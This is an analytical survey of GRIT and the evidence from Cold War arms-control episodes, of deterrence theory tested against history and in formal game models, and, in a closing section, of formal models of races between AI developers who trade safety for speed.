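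Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues studied the gradual part of GRIT. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players make separate decisions about how far to trust a partner and whether to cooperate, so they can begin by risking little and risk more as trust grows. Across six studies, players cooperated far more than in comparable standard games, in some cases about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers connect this to GRIT, though their players were not following Osgood's rules about announcements.

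These experiments are good evidence that taking small risks and making intentions clear helps strangers cooperate when the stakes are small. They are weaker evidence about states, because the subjects had no allies to reassure, no generals to overrule and no history of being invaded.

### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

The most famous historical case began on 10 June 1963, when Kennedy said in a speech at American University in Washington that both sides in the Cold War had to change, and that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not be the first to resume. The Soviets stopped jamming American radio so that their citizens could hear the speech, and printed it in full in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The superpowers agreed on the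 hotline that month, and in about six weeks they completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

Other steps followed. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) lists matching announcements of cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear explosives, and small troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe. Nobody negotiated these in detail or verified them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

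The sociologist Amitai Etzioni named the episode "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article and judged it a success while it lasted. By the autumn of 1963 it was stalling. Kennedy's advisers thought Western hopes were rising too high, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election was coming. In Etzioni's account, the experiment stopped partly because Moscow had begun proposing steps of its own, which Washington had to match to keep relations from souring. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) argues that Etzioni overlooked further exchanges under President Johnson.

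It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn wrote both the Belfer Center article and a later one, and both describe Kennedy as familiar with Osgood's ideas. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser at the time, later said that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no further steps in mind when he made the speech. Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, with a note that a man from Ann Arbor, Michigan, had sent it. The listing shows that a copy reached the White House, but not that anyone read it. Osgood advised the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but only from 1964.

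GRIT could have worked even if Kennedy had never heard of it, so it matters more whether his speech caused what followed. Eisenhower had already wanted a test ban since 1958, when Soviet scientists joined a study of how to verify one. According to a Hoover Institution paper, Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to keep trying for a complete ban. His staff also consulted the Soviets informally before the speech. Bunn and Holloway found that in most cases where one side reciprocated the other's unilateral step, the two had talked first.

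Both governments also had strong reasons to settle. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the treaty to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to Khrushchev, who was desperate to reduce the cost of the arms race. The treaty's terms came from the negotiations, and by allowing underground tests they let both sides keep improving their weapons.

Both leaders wanted a bargain, and the speech probably made it easier and quicker to conclude. The later cuts in spending and nuclear materials fit GRIT better than the treaty does, because the two sides made them without years of formal talks. But those cuts too came after private consultation, which Osgood's theory doesn't require.

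### Gorbachev's initiatives

In 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times before ending it in early 1987. In December 1988 he announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men, without asking for an equal cut in return.

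If the Cold War was largely a security dilemma, Osgood's strategy was what it needed. *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) takes that perspective and quotes Robert Jervis's suggestion that the conflict may have been "an unavoidable tragedy" with no evil party.

In 1990, the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman described Soviet policy under Gorbachev as a "super" version of GRIT. They worked with *event data*, in which researchers score reported actions by one country towards another on a scale from hostile to friendly. In their simulations of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, the most effective strategy was a version of GRIT in which the initiator steadily increased its cooperation. They based their view of Gorbachev's policy more on description than on a statistical test.

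Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff ran such a test in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*. They scored Soviet behaviour towards the United States for each month from 1948 to 1989, subtracting hostile actions from cooperative ones. They estimated that Gorbachev's arrival in office in March 1985 raised the score permanently by about 35 points. They found no measurable effect in the months when he announced major unilateral steps, whether they tested those steps alone or in addition to his arrival.

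This result is weaker evidence against GRIT than it looks. GRIT predicts that the initiator's steps will make its rival more cooperative, but the score measured how cooperative Soviet policy was. A test of GRIT would need to measure whether the United States became more cooperative after Soviet initiatives. The model also estimated the effect in the month of each announcement, whereas Osgood expected trust to build over many steps. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their data might give too little weight to unspoken bargaining.

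Their study is more useful for comparing other explanations, such as the argument by many American writers that Reagan's military build-up forced Moscow to give way. In the data, American behaviour did not worsen significantly when Reagan took office, because the main downturn had come under Carter. Soviet actions followed American ones more closely under Reagan than before, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show that American pressure caused Soviet cooperation. They also couldn't test the effect of Soviet economic weakness, which changed too slowly for monthly data to capture.

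They also could not cleanly separate Gorbachev's beliefs from his strategy, because a new leader who wanted better relations would have made both unilateral offers and ordinary diplomatic concessions. A model in which the change began in December 1984 fitted almost as well. Gorbachev was already standing in for his sick predecessor at meetings by then, which suggests that his personality mattered more than his formal appointment.

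The test moratorium is a poor example of GRIT succeeding, because the United States never joined it and the political scientist Alexander George thought it had too many conditions to count as GRIT. Gorbachev's persistence did follow Osgood's rule that an initiator should carry on without an immediate response. It may have made later offers easier to believe, but there is no way to tell from the moratorium alone. GRIT therefore plausibly helped reduce tension in these years, but there is much better evidence that Gorbachev himself did.

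### The withdrawals of 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy most of them. He also removed nuclear weapons from surface ships and took strategic bombers off alert. Gorbachev replied in October with similar measures, and Russia continued them after the Soviet Union collapsed. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever.

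As Osgood had recommended, Bush acted before getting an agreement, and Gorbachev was free to choose his response. Bush didn't need the approval of two thirds of the Senate to begin, nor did Gorbachev need a vote in Moscow. Detailed talks on thousands of small nuclear weapons might have taken years, and the Soviet Union collapsed within months.

But Bush began with one very large step, whereas Osgood would have started small and built up. Bush could do this because tension was already low. Both governments also had their own reasons to get rid of many of these weapons, especially when a disintegrating Soviet state might lose control of them. The psychologist Daniel Druckman argued that reciprocity is more often a result of better relations than a cause of them, and 1991 fits his view well. It shows that rivals who no longer expect war can reduce weapons quickly by example, whereas Osgood claimed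 that example could lead rivals to stop expecting war.

### Could a rival exploit it?

Druckman also saw a dilemma for any government starting the process. A step small enough to be safe will probably go unnoticed, while one large enough to impress the enemy will leave the initiator vulnerable. Heinrich thinks gradual steps avoid this dilemma because each one carries little risk. They fit Jervis's 1976 description of policies that bring large gains if a government is right about its rival and only tolerable losses if it is wrong. Removing 50 warheads from an arsenal of thousands is such a step, since it hardly reduces a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike.

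This reply is convincing about the early steps but gets weaker as the stakes rise. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that GRIT gives no assurance that a government trustworthy on small matters will remain so on large ones. An aggressor that knows Osgood's rules can answer every small step and cheat on a big one. In the earlier calculation, A learned something from each answered step only because a peaceful rival was more likely than an aggressive one to answer it. If an aggressive rival also answers four times in five, A's estimate stays at 50 per cent however many exchanges take place.

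A government can reduce this danger by paying attention to what the rival gives up. An aggressor can send an orchestra to Washington without weakening itself, but scrapping the missiles it would need for a first strike would defeat its purpose. GRIT's two main advocates disagreed about which kind of step to take. Etzioni favoured mainly symbolic steps, while Osgood thought they should reduce the real military threat to the other side. Symbolic steps are safer for the initiator, but each side learns less about the other from them.

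Steps that a government can easily reverse have the same drawback. The Belfer Center article recommends them because the initiator can undo them without losing much if the rival doesn't respond. A suspicious rival will notice this and may wait for a more permanent step.

### Domestic opposition and forgotten failures

Irving Louis Horowitz, the sociologist who had called game theory the "operational codebook" of Kennedy's administration, was sympathetic to unilateral steps but doubted that politicians could sustain them. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, he pointed out that many factory workers depended on arms contracts and might be frightened by the prospect of peace. American politicians had also come to use competition with communism to motivate voters. He thought advocates relied too much on officials behaving reasonably under stress, when reasonable behaviour had brought few rewards.

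Heinrich replies that small steps should provoke less opposition than unilateral disarmament, because they leave the country's defences in place. Presidents can also take many of them without a treaty. But Etzioni's account of 1963 supports Horowitz, since domestic politics and allied complaints helped end an experiment that was going well abroad. GRIT requires a government to persist through disappointments, which is hard for a president facing an election.

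Advocates also tend to pick their cases from episodes that ended well. A fair test would list every conciliatory step that either superpower took, including those the other side ignored, and compare what happened afterwards with periods when neither side took any. Two rivals who are both tired of spending money may start cutting their spending at about the same time, and it will look as if one was responding to the other. Bunn mentions a more recent failure. The Biden administration promised not to test anti-satellite missiles of a type that creates debris in orbit, and scores of countries made the same promise, but by June 2023 neither Russia nor China had.

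The best reply is that a method that often fails can still be worth using if failure does little harm. Suppose a step loses 1 unit if the rival ignores it and gains 10 if the rival reciprocates. The step is worth taking if the chance of reciprocation is above one in eleven. The historical record can't establish that chance precisely, but it gives little reason to think the chance is always below one in eleven. Where failure would do serious harm, advocates need much better evidence than they have.

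George Downs and David Rocke found that large cooperative gestures are likely to work when the rival probably doesn't prefer continued conflict and can see the gesture clearly, and when the leader making it takes a long view. Kennedy and Bush acted in roughly these circumstances.

### The case for trying again

Bidgood argued in 2021 that the United States and Russia should return to GRIT. She thought Kennedy and Bush had used it to break down each side's image of the other as an enemy. She expected the pandemic to strain military budgets, which would make restraint more attractive. Unilateral steps could also suit countries with different kinds of weapons, because they wouldn't have to agree on how many missiles equal a bomber. Other nuclear powers could join too.

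Her argument about flexibility is still good, but later events weakened her argument about budgets. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine eleven months after the article appeared, and military spending rose. In 2023 Bunn still recommended steps such as taking some American missiles off alert, but he admitted that Biden faced an obstacle Kennedy had not. Russian troops were still fighting in Ukraine, whereas the Soviets had removed their missiles from Cuba before Kennedy gave his speech.

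## Deterrence theory tested against history, and later formal models, from 1974

Advocates of Osgood's plan tended to pick episodes that ended well. Scholars who checked deterrence theory against history had the opposite problem: failures were easier to study, because they led to crises that left many documents, whereas a threat that stopped the enemy from moving might leave almost no evidence.

In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke asked the same questions about eleven episodes, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In most of them the United States was trying to protect another country or territory, often from something less than a full-scale attack. George and Smoke found that challengers seldom ignored an American commitment but often worked around it. A government that saw no commitment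 might try to seize what it wanted, as North Korea did in 1950. One that was unsure might test the commitment with a small, reversible move. One that faced a firm commitment might apply pressure that was hard to answer with force, as Stalin did when he cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. With very few exceptions, challengers acted only when they believed they could calculate and control the risks.

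These findings suggest that a stronger threat doesn't always make deterrence work. Stalin may well have expected the Americans to fight if he attacked Berlin, so he chose a move that left it to them to fire the first shot.

### The exchange of 1989

In January 1989 *World Politics* published a symposium on whether such case studies had refuted deterrence theory. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, argued that they had not. As they stated the theory, a challenger attacks only if it expects to do better by attacking than by leaving things alone, given the costs of war and the chances of winning and of retaliation. They thought case studies were essential for suggesting ideas but "so biased as to be useless" as tests, because researchers had mostly studied crises.

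The historical cases were also hard to classify. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan. The political scientist Bruce Russett counted the crisis as a success for deterrence, George and Smoke counted it as a failure, and Richard Ned Lebow left it out because it wasn't acute enough.

George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, replied that the theory could not predict the outcome of individual cases, because nobody had said how to measure its terms. They added that deterrence can fail in several ways, so one general rule is unlikely to cover them all, and that the theory neglected promises and rewards, which may also persuade a rival not to attack.

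Lebow and Stein (1989) argued in *Rational Deterrence Theory* that the evidence contradicted deterrence theorists' usual assumptions that a challenger calculates rationally, takes risks to make gains, has no domestic constraints and knows whether it is the challenger or the defender. They called the theories accounts of "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". In their view, leaders who gambled for gain were fairly uncommon, and some leaders made the calculations the theory predicted and then acted against them. They cited studies of Khrushchev in 1962 that explained his missiles in Cuba as an attempt to avoid a loss.

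Achen and Snidal disagreed about whether leaders really calculate in this way, but held that it didn't matter as long as leaders behaved as if they did. But if a theorist can decide after the event which beliefs and values a leader must have had, almost any decision will fit the theory. In May 1967, for example, Egypt's war minister estimated that his forces could handle the American Sixth Fleet if it intervened for Israel. Lebow and Stein asked whether this was disturbed reasoning, which the theory doesn't cover, or a miscalculation, which counts against it.

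### Why crises are a misleading sample

Achen and Snidal's complaint about bias is easier to defend. Suppose one state might attack another in each of 100 disputes, and deterrence holds in 90 of them, so the potential attacker does nothing. The other ten become crises. A researcher who studies only those ten will find that deterrence failed every time, although it held in 90 per cent of disputes.

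The bias can also hide what makes deterrence work. Suppose that in half of the 100 disputes the challenger expects the defender to fight, and in the other half it doubts this. In each crisis the defender answers the first challenge with a threat of its own:

| | Challenger expects a fight | Challenger doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 50 | 50 |
| Crises | 2 | 8 |
| Crises in which the defender's new threat stops an attack | 0 | 4 |
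| Attacks | 2 | 4 |

A believable commitment halves the number of attacks in this example. But of the ten crises, deterrence failed in both where the defender's commitment was believable and succeeded in half of the others. Anyone who looked only at crises would wrongly conclude that defenders do better when their commitments are doubted.

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, used this reasoning to explain why two reviews of the same crises disagreed. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 58 crises in which a state threatened to defend another country, and found that the threat worked in 34 of them. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of these cases as real tests of deterrence and found at most two successes. Both pairs defined success the same way, but Fearon pointed out that Lebow and Stein had excluded cases in which the threats seemed insincere. In the remaining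 crises, the challenger had expected resistance and gone ahead anyway, so a threat that confirmed this expectation was unlikely to stop it.

Fearon's argument depends on leaders being worse off if they threaten and then back down, since they may look weak to voters. A government that is only bluffing therefore has more reason to stay out of a crisis if it expects resistance. As a result, the governments that enter are more determined, on average, than those that only considered entering.

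The crisis of July 1914 illustrates this. Austria's leaders already expected Serbia to reject their ultimatum, so Serbia's mobilisation was believable and changed nothing. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia was about as likely to fight as not, and that Britain was less likely to. When a fairly clear British warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, he cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, although German leaders kept hoping until 4 August that Britain would stay out. The British threat was less believable than the Serbian one but had more effect. Still, Fearon chose the example, and the estimate of Bethmann's beliefs comes largely from his assistant's diary.

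It's harder to say which 100 disputes belong in the sample. If 80 of the 90 peaceful ones involved governments that never wanted to attack, deterrence worked in only 10 of the other 20 disputes. Including such disputes inflates the success rate, but it also understates how much believable commitments help. In the table, these commitments reduce the rate of attack from 8 to 4 per cent. If half the disputes in each column never involved a potential attacker, they reduce the rate among the rest from 16 to 8 per cent. Achen and Snidal made a similar calculation about alliances with a superpower. George and Smoke's cases are also less biased as evidence of how challengers get round commitments, which can be studied only where someone tried.

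### Powell's brinkmanship models

Fearon's model includes *private information*, facts that one side knows about itself and the other has to guess. Robert Powell had already used this idea to analyse brinkmanship in papers published in 1987 and 1988. Schelling had argued that a government that would never choose nuclear war could still frighten its rival into giving way by taking steps that made an accidental war more likely. In Powell's models, two states take turns choosing whether to give up or escalate, and each escalation raises the chance of a disaster that neither controls. A state's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it will accept in order to win.

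In a simplified version, giving up is worth 0 to either side and disaster is worth −90. Winning is worth 10 to A and 30 to B. A will therefore accept up to a 10 per cent risk of disaster to win, and B up to 25 per cent. If both know this, A gives up at once and neither side runs any risk.

Now suppose that A doesn't know how much B cares. A can take a step that carries a 4 per cent risk of disaster, then give up if B stands firm. This is worth 9.6c − 3.6 to A, where c is the chance that B gives up, so A should take the step if c is above three eighths. B doesn't know how much A cares either. It may conclude from A's step that A would run a 40 per cent risk, and give up even though B is more determined than A.

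So the more resolute side doesn't always win, and a crisis can happen because each side is unsure of the other. Both results count against treating a crisis as a simple contest of nerves. Each step in the model is worth taking when the time comes, so the model doesn't rely on the non-credible threat of deliberate suicide. But to use it, a government would have to know the chance that one more naval patrol or alert would lead to nuclear war. Rapoport's objection to probabilities that aren't based on frequencies applies fully here.

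### Perfect deterrence theory

Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour took a different approach in *Perfect Deterrence* (2000). The name comes from Selten's rule that a threat is credible only if the player would want to carry it out when the time came. Zagare begins *Perfect Deterrence Theory* by criticizing strategists who used the game of Chicken to describe the Cold War. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in that game, so they could not explain why the peace lasted. They had to assume that leaders were rational when deterred by threats and irrational when making threats of mutual destruction.

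Zagare and Kilgour let the players' preferences vary. A threat is *capable* if the other side would rather keep the status quo than have the threat carried out. It is *credible* if the side that makes it would rather fight than give way. In the simplest of their games, a challenger may make a demand, the defender may concede or resist, and the challenger may then back down or fight. The table gives Zagare's rankings for three versions, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the challenger's first:

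| | No demand | Defender concedes | Challenger backs down | Both fight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War suits the challenger | 2, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | War |
| Neither side would fight | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | No demand |
| Only the challenger would fight | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | Defender concedes |

In the first row, the defender would certainly fight, but war would not hurt the challenger enough to stop it from making the demand. In the second, the defender would not fight a war, but it knows that the challenger would back down if resisted. The defender would therefore resist, so the challenger never makes the demand. In the third, the only change is that the challenger would not back down, and deterrence fails. An analyst who asked only whether the defender's threat was credible would wrongly expect peace in the first game and a failure of deterrence in the second.

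When the players are unsure of each other's preferences, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo, but there are usually others, and some of them include war. Zagare concludes that nuclear peace is fragile. Rapoport had earlier complained that non-zero-sum games have too many solutions, and the same problem makes this theory hard to refute. Zagare explains the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis by Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy would use force if necessary, and the First World War by mistaken beliefs that the other side would give way. Both explanations may be right, but the model would have allowed peace or war in both cases.

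The theory gives clearer advice about the losses from war. Suppose a challenger would gain 2 from attacking an ally, not counting its losses in war, and the defender would lose 5 if it gave up the ally. If each side would lose less than 2 in a war, the challenger attacks even though it expects to fight. If each would lose between 2 and 5, the defender's threat to fight deters the attack. Above 5, the defender would rather give up the ally than fight, and the challenger knows it. More destructive weapons therefore help only up to a point, and Zagare recommends a modest arsenal and large arms reductions. Signorino and Tarar (2006) also found that many of the factors in deterrence can help at first but hurt as they increase further.

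Zagare contrasts this advice with a "classical" school that he says favours huge arsenals and opposes significant arms cuts. That is unfair to Schelling, who spent years on arms control. Their real disagreement is about bargaining. Schelling explored how a government might win by making a commitment it couldn't reverse, while Zagare recommends offering to cooperate if the other side does and threatening not to if it doesn't, which is close to tit for tat. Zagare quotes Morgenstern, game theory's co-founder, who warned in 1961 that tactics like Schelling's would be "dangerous should they have an influence on policy".

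Huth found that firm but flexible bargaining and matching the rival's deployments were associated with success. But his cases were crises, and Fearon had shown that a pattern among crises may be reversed among disputes in general. Other tests avoid this problem. Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush examined 2,536 settlements of conflicts between 1816 and 1992 and found that settlements imposed by one side lasted longer than negotiated ones. They had predicted this from the theory, which holds that peace is easier to keep when only one side wants to change the status quo. The result held after they controlled for the balance of power and several other factors, but it depends on treating an imposed settlement as a sign that only one side is dissatisfied.

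Quackenbush later tested the outcomes the equilibria predicted among pairs of states with active political relations, so his test included disputes that never became crises. Zagare calls this the best evidence for the theory, and the design is better than counting crises. However, Quackenbush had to build his own measures of what each government valued, and the result is only as reliable as those measures.

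### Walt's complaint and the replies

By the 1990s formal models had become common in American political science. According to one count, 22 per cent of the articles in the *American Political Science Review* between 1980 and 1993 used rational choice theory. Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, asked what the study of war had gained from them. He judged theories by their precision and consistency, their originality, and their fit with the facts. He thought the formal work did well on consistency, but it had produced few new hypotheses and its authors had seldom tested it carefully. Walt preferred the first wave of theorists, including Schelling, who had used simple illustrations and warned against treating strategy as a branch of mathematics.

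Fearon's argument answers the charge about originality well. Few people would have guessed, without working through the signals step by step, that the most believable threats in crises are the most likely to fail. But Fearon tested the argument mainly on a handful of examples, which supports Walt's other complaint. Quackenbush's large test came out in 2011, twelve years after Walt's article, so Walt had a fair point about the work he was reviewing.

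Walt also charged that Zagare and Kilgour had reinvented older deterrence theory. Zagare denied this in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now* (2013), arguing that their theory reached different conclusions about parity, the costs of war and how to bargain. He also thinks logical consistency matters more than Walt allows, because evidence can't refute a theory that implies both a claim and its opposite.

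In the same article, Zagare replied to critics who thought the models assumed cool, well-informed leaders. He requires only that people act for a reason, and their goals may be foolish, emotional or based on false information. This answers part of Lebow and Stein's objection, but it also means that one can conclude very little from the theory without knowing what the leaders want and believe.

Quackenbush applied the theory and concluded that a national missile defence could make deterrence more stable. Zagare, using the same theory, thought that an American system would probably undermine stability in the long run if it antagonised Russia or China. He did not find the disagreement embarrassing, and compared it to two economists who share a model but expect different rates of growth. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but an official who asked both men for advice would have got conflicting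 advice and could not have used the mathematics to choose between them.

### Why the superpowers kept racing

Political scientists such as Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz argued that two states have little reason to compete if each has a secure second strike, the ability to destroy the other after absorbing an attack. Under this theory, which they called the theory of the nuclear revolution, neither state can win a nuclear war, so extra missiles, allies and strategic territory matter much less than before. Yet the superpowers built new weapons throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

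In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Green used declassified American documents from 1969 to 1979 to explain why the United States kept racing despite the nuclear stalemate. Green found that American leaders never believed the stalemate was permanent. They worried that improvements in Soviet technology would expose their missiles, bombers and submarines. They also doubted that Moscow accepted the stalemate, partly because it was building deep shelters for party officials. A 1975 intelligence estimate judged that the Soviets probably expected civil defence to help their state survive a nuclear war. American leaders thought their country was better at improving weapons than at outproducing a command economy, so they used arms control to limit numbers while they competed on quality. Mahnken introduces a discussion of the book in *Book Review Roundtable*.

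This is strong evidence that American policy did not follow the theory of stability, even in the decade of the ABM Treaty. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who reviewed the book in the roundtable, replied that Waltz and Jervis were saying what governments should do. They knew that Washington ignored them, and Waltz complained of "decades of fuzzy thinking in high places". Sagan preferred to test whether the arms race made accidental war more likely, but admitted that this is hard because no such war has happened.

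Sagan also thinks Green gives civilian leaders too much credit for the war plans. Nixon's 1974 directive required plans that held strikes on Soviet cities in reserve. In the 1980s, officials discovered that military planners had defined "city" so that the cities would have been destroyed even if the president had ordered them spared. For a decade, the targeting plan had failed to carry out the most Schelling-like idea in American nuclear policy.

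Another reviewer, Jasen Castillo, accepted most of Green's argument but doubted that an American advantage would have been worth much. If the Soviet Union had 1,000 warheads and an American first strike destroyed 98 per cent of them, 20 would survive. Better American missiles might reduce that to five, which could still destroy five cities. Castillo also noted that the small improvement might be dangerous. If striking first limits the damage even a little, both sides have some reason to strike before the other does, which they would not have if it made no difference.

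Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, reviews Green's book alongside three others that attack the same theory. All four show nuclear powers competing hard, but they also accept that major war between them is unlikely. Avey thinks the fear of losing control of a war explains much of this caution. If so, the theory's prediction about war has held up better than its prediction about arms races. Avey also finds a tension in the theory's use of Schelling. If leaders win crises by taking risks, and both sides try it, war becomes more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that mutual vulnerability makes everyone careful.

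### One defender and two challengers

Almost all of this theory deals with two sides. In 2022 the US Defense Department expected China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would give the United States two large nuclear rivals. Zagare (2023) argues that how one defender might deal with two challengers depends partly on how the challengers are related. If they act independently in separate disputes, he sees no need for a new theory, because whatever deters the challenger that is harder to deter will also deter the other.

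Suppose the United States has 1,000 missiles and either rival could destroy 60 per cent of them. If one rival attacked, 400 would survive. If both attacked together, only about 160 would survive, and the United States would need them against two countries. It could build more missiles to make up the difference, but each rival would then face a larger American force than was needed to deter it alone, and would have more reason to fear a first strike.

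## Formal models of AI races, 2013–2026

Deterrence theorists ask when one state will attack another. Since 2013, researchers have used similar mathematics to study the risk that rivals developing AI will neglect safety in order to finish first. In these models, the disaster is an accident that competition makes more likely.

### Trading safety for speed

Later researchers often cite the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety. If that is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance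 of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures *enmity*. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning is worth es more than losing, because a winner's expected payoff is s and a loser's is s(1 − e). But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. Risk therefore rises with enmity and with the number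 of teams. It falls as µ rises, because lowering safety is then less likely to change who wins.

If every team knows every capability, the leader needs only enough of a lead to discourage the runner-up. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level, so winning would be worth 0.2. Losing to the leader is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by taking the risk. With a smaller lead, the leader would have to choose a lower safety level.

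The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on the parameter values, as the fourth row shows. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but in the last two rows it lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

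"Racing to the Precipice" presents its model as a simplification that might help people plan and regulate new technologies. It assumes a chance of disaster that rises as teams skimp on precautions, and does not try to show that AI is dangerous. The paper acknowledges that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other, but the model leaves this effect out. Each team in the model chooses its level of safety once, so it can't respond to what a rival does later.

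### When catching up makes a race safer

When all capabilities are known, the closest races in this model are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that a close race can also be safer. Its players are two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait or use the technology it has. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A weaker version that it understands better is safer. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1.

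They compare this choice to President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded. This made a quick response more likely, but Eisenhower knew it also made an unintended war more likely.

The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. In a simplified example, a state is behind and expects to lose if it waits. Its own win is worth 0, a disaster −1 and a rival's win −e, where e measures hostility. If it rushes, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Rushing is therefore worth −0.2 − 0.4e and waiting −e, so the state rushes if e is above one third. If it catches up, it can have the same chance of winning with only a 5 per cent risk of disaster, which is better than waiting if e is above one ninth.

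If a bitter rival (e = 0.6) catches up, the risk therefore falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If a milder rival (e = 0.2) catches up, the risk rises from zero to 5 per cent, because that rival would not have tried while it was behind. A state so far behind that rushing gave it only a 5 per cent chance of winning would stay out unless e was above 0.8.

The same example shows how safety research can backfire. A state with an e of 0.3 doesn't rush when the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If researchers bring the risk down to 15 per cent, rushing becomes worthwhile at any e above 0.27, so the state rushes and the danger rises from nothing to 15 per cent. Stafford and colleagues also find this effect in their full model. In one of their examples, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17 per cent, but at somewhat higher risks the laggard can hold back.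 Further safety improvements clearly help once the technology is safe enough that both states would use it at every stage.

To check these results, they let a disaster harm only the state that caused it, removed the perfectly safe final stage of knowledge, and added more states. Both main results could still occur, and reducing enmity never increased the risk. But they fixed the speed of research in advance, and they studied the safest equilibrium whenever there were several, so a real race could go worse. They warned against treating the results as general advice to help a laggard or hold it back, since reducing enmity might work better.

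*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only for certain sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

### How an accident cost changes the game

An invented example, which comes from none of the published models, shows how the size of the risk can change the kind of game. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. They get 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now subtract an expected accident cost c from both whenever either is fast:

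| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | −c, 4 − c |
| A is fast | 4 − c, −c | 1 − c, 1 − c |

If B is fast, A always scores 1 point more by being fast too. If B is careful, A does better by being fast only when 4 − c is more than 3, or when c is below 1. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when c is below 1 and an assurance game when c is above 1. In the assurance game, A should be careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above 1/c. That threshold is 80 per cent when c is 1.25 and 25 per cent when c is 4.

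However large c is, it remains an equilibrium for both developers to be fast, because A can't prevent the accident by being careful if the other developer is fast. This assumes that a second fast developer adds no danger. If each fast developer adds its own c to the cost that both bear, being careful is the dominant strategy once c is above 1. The same is true if each developer suffers only from its own accidents. Whether a high risk will stop a race therefore depends on how much one developer can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

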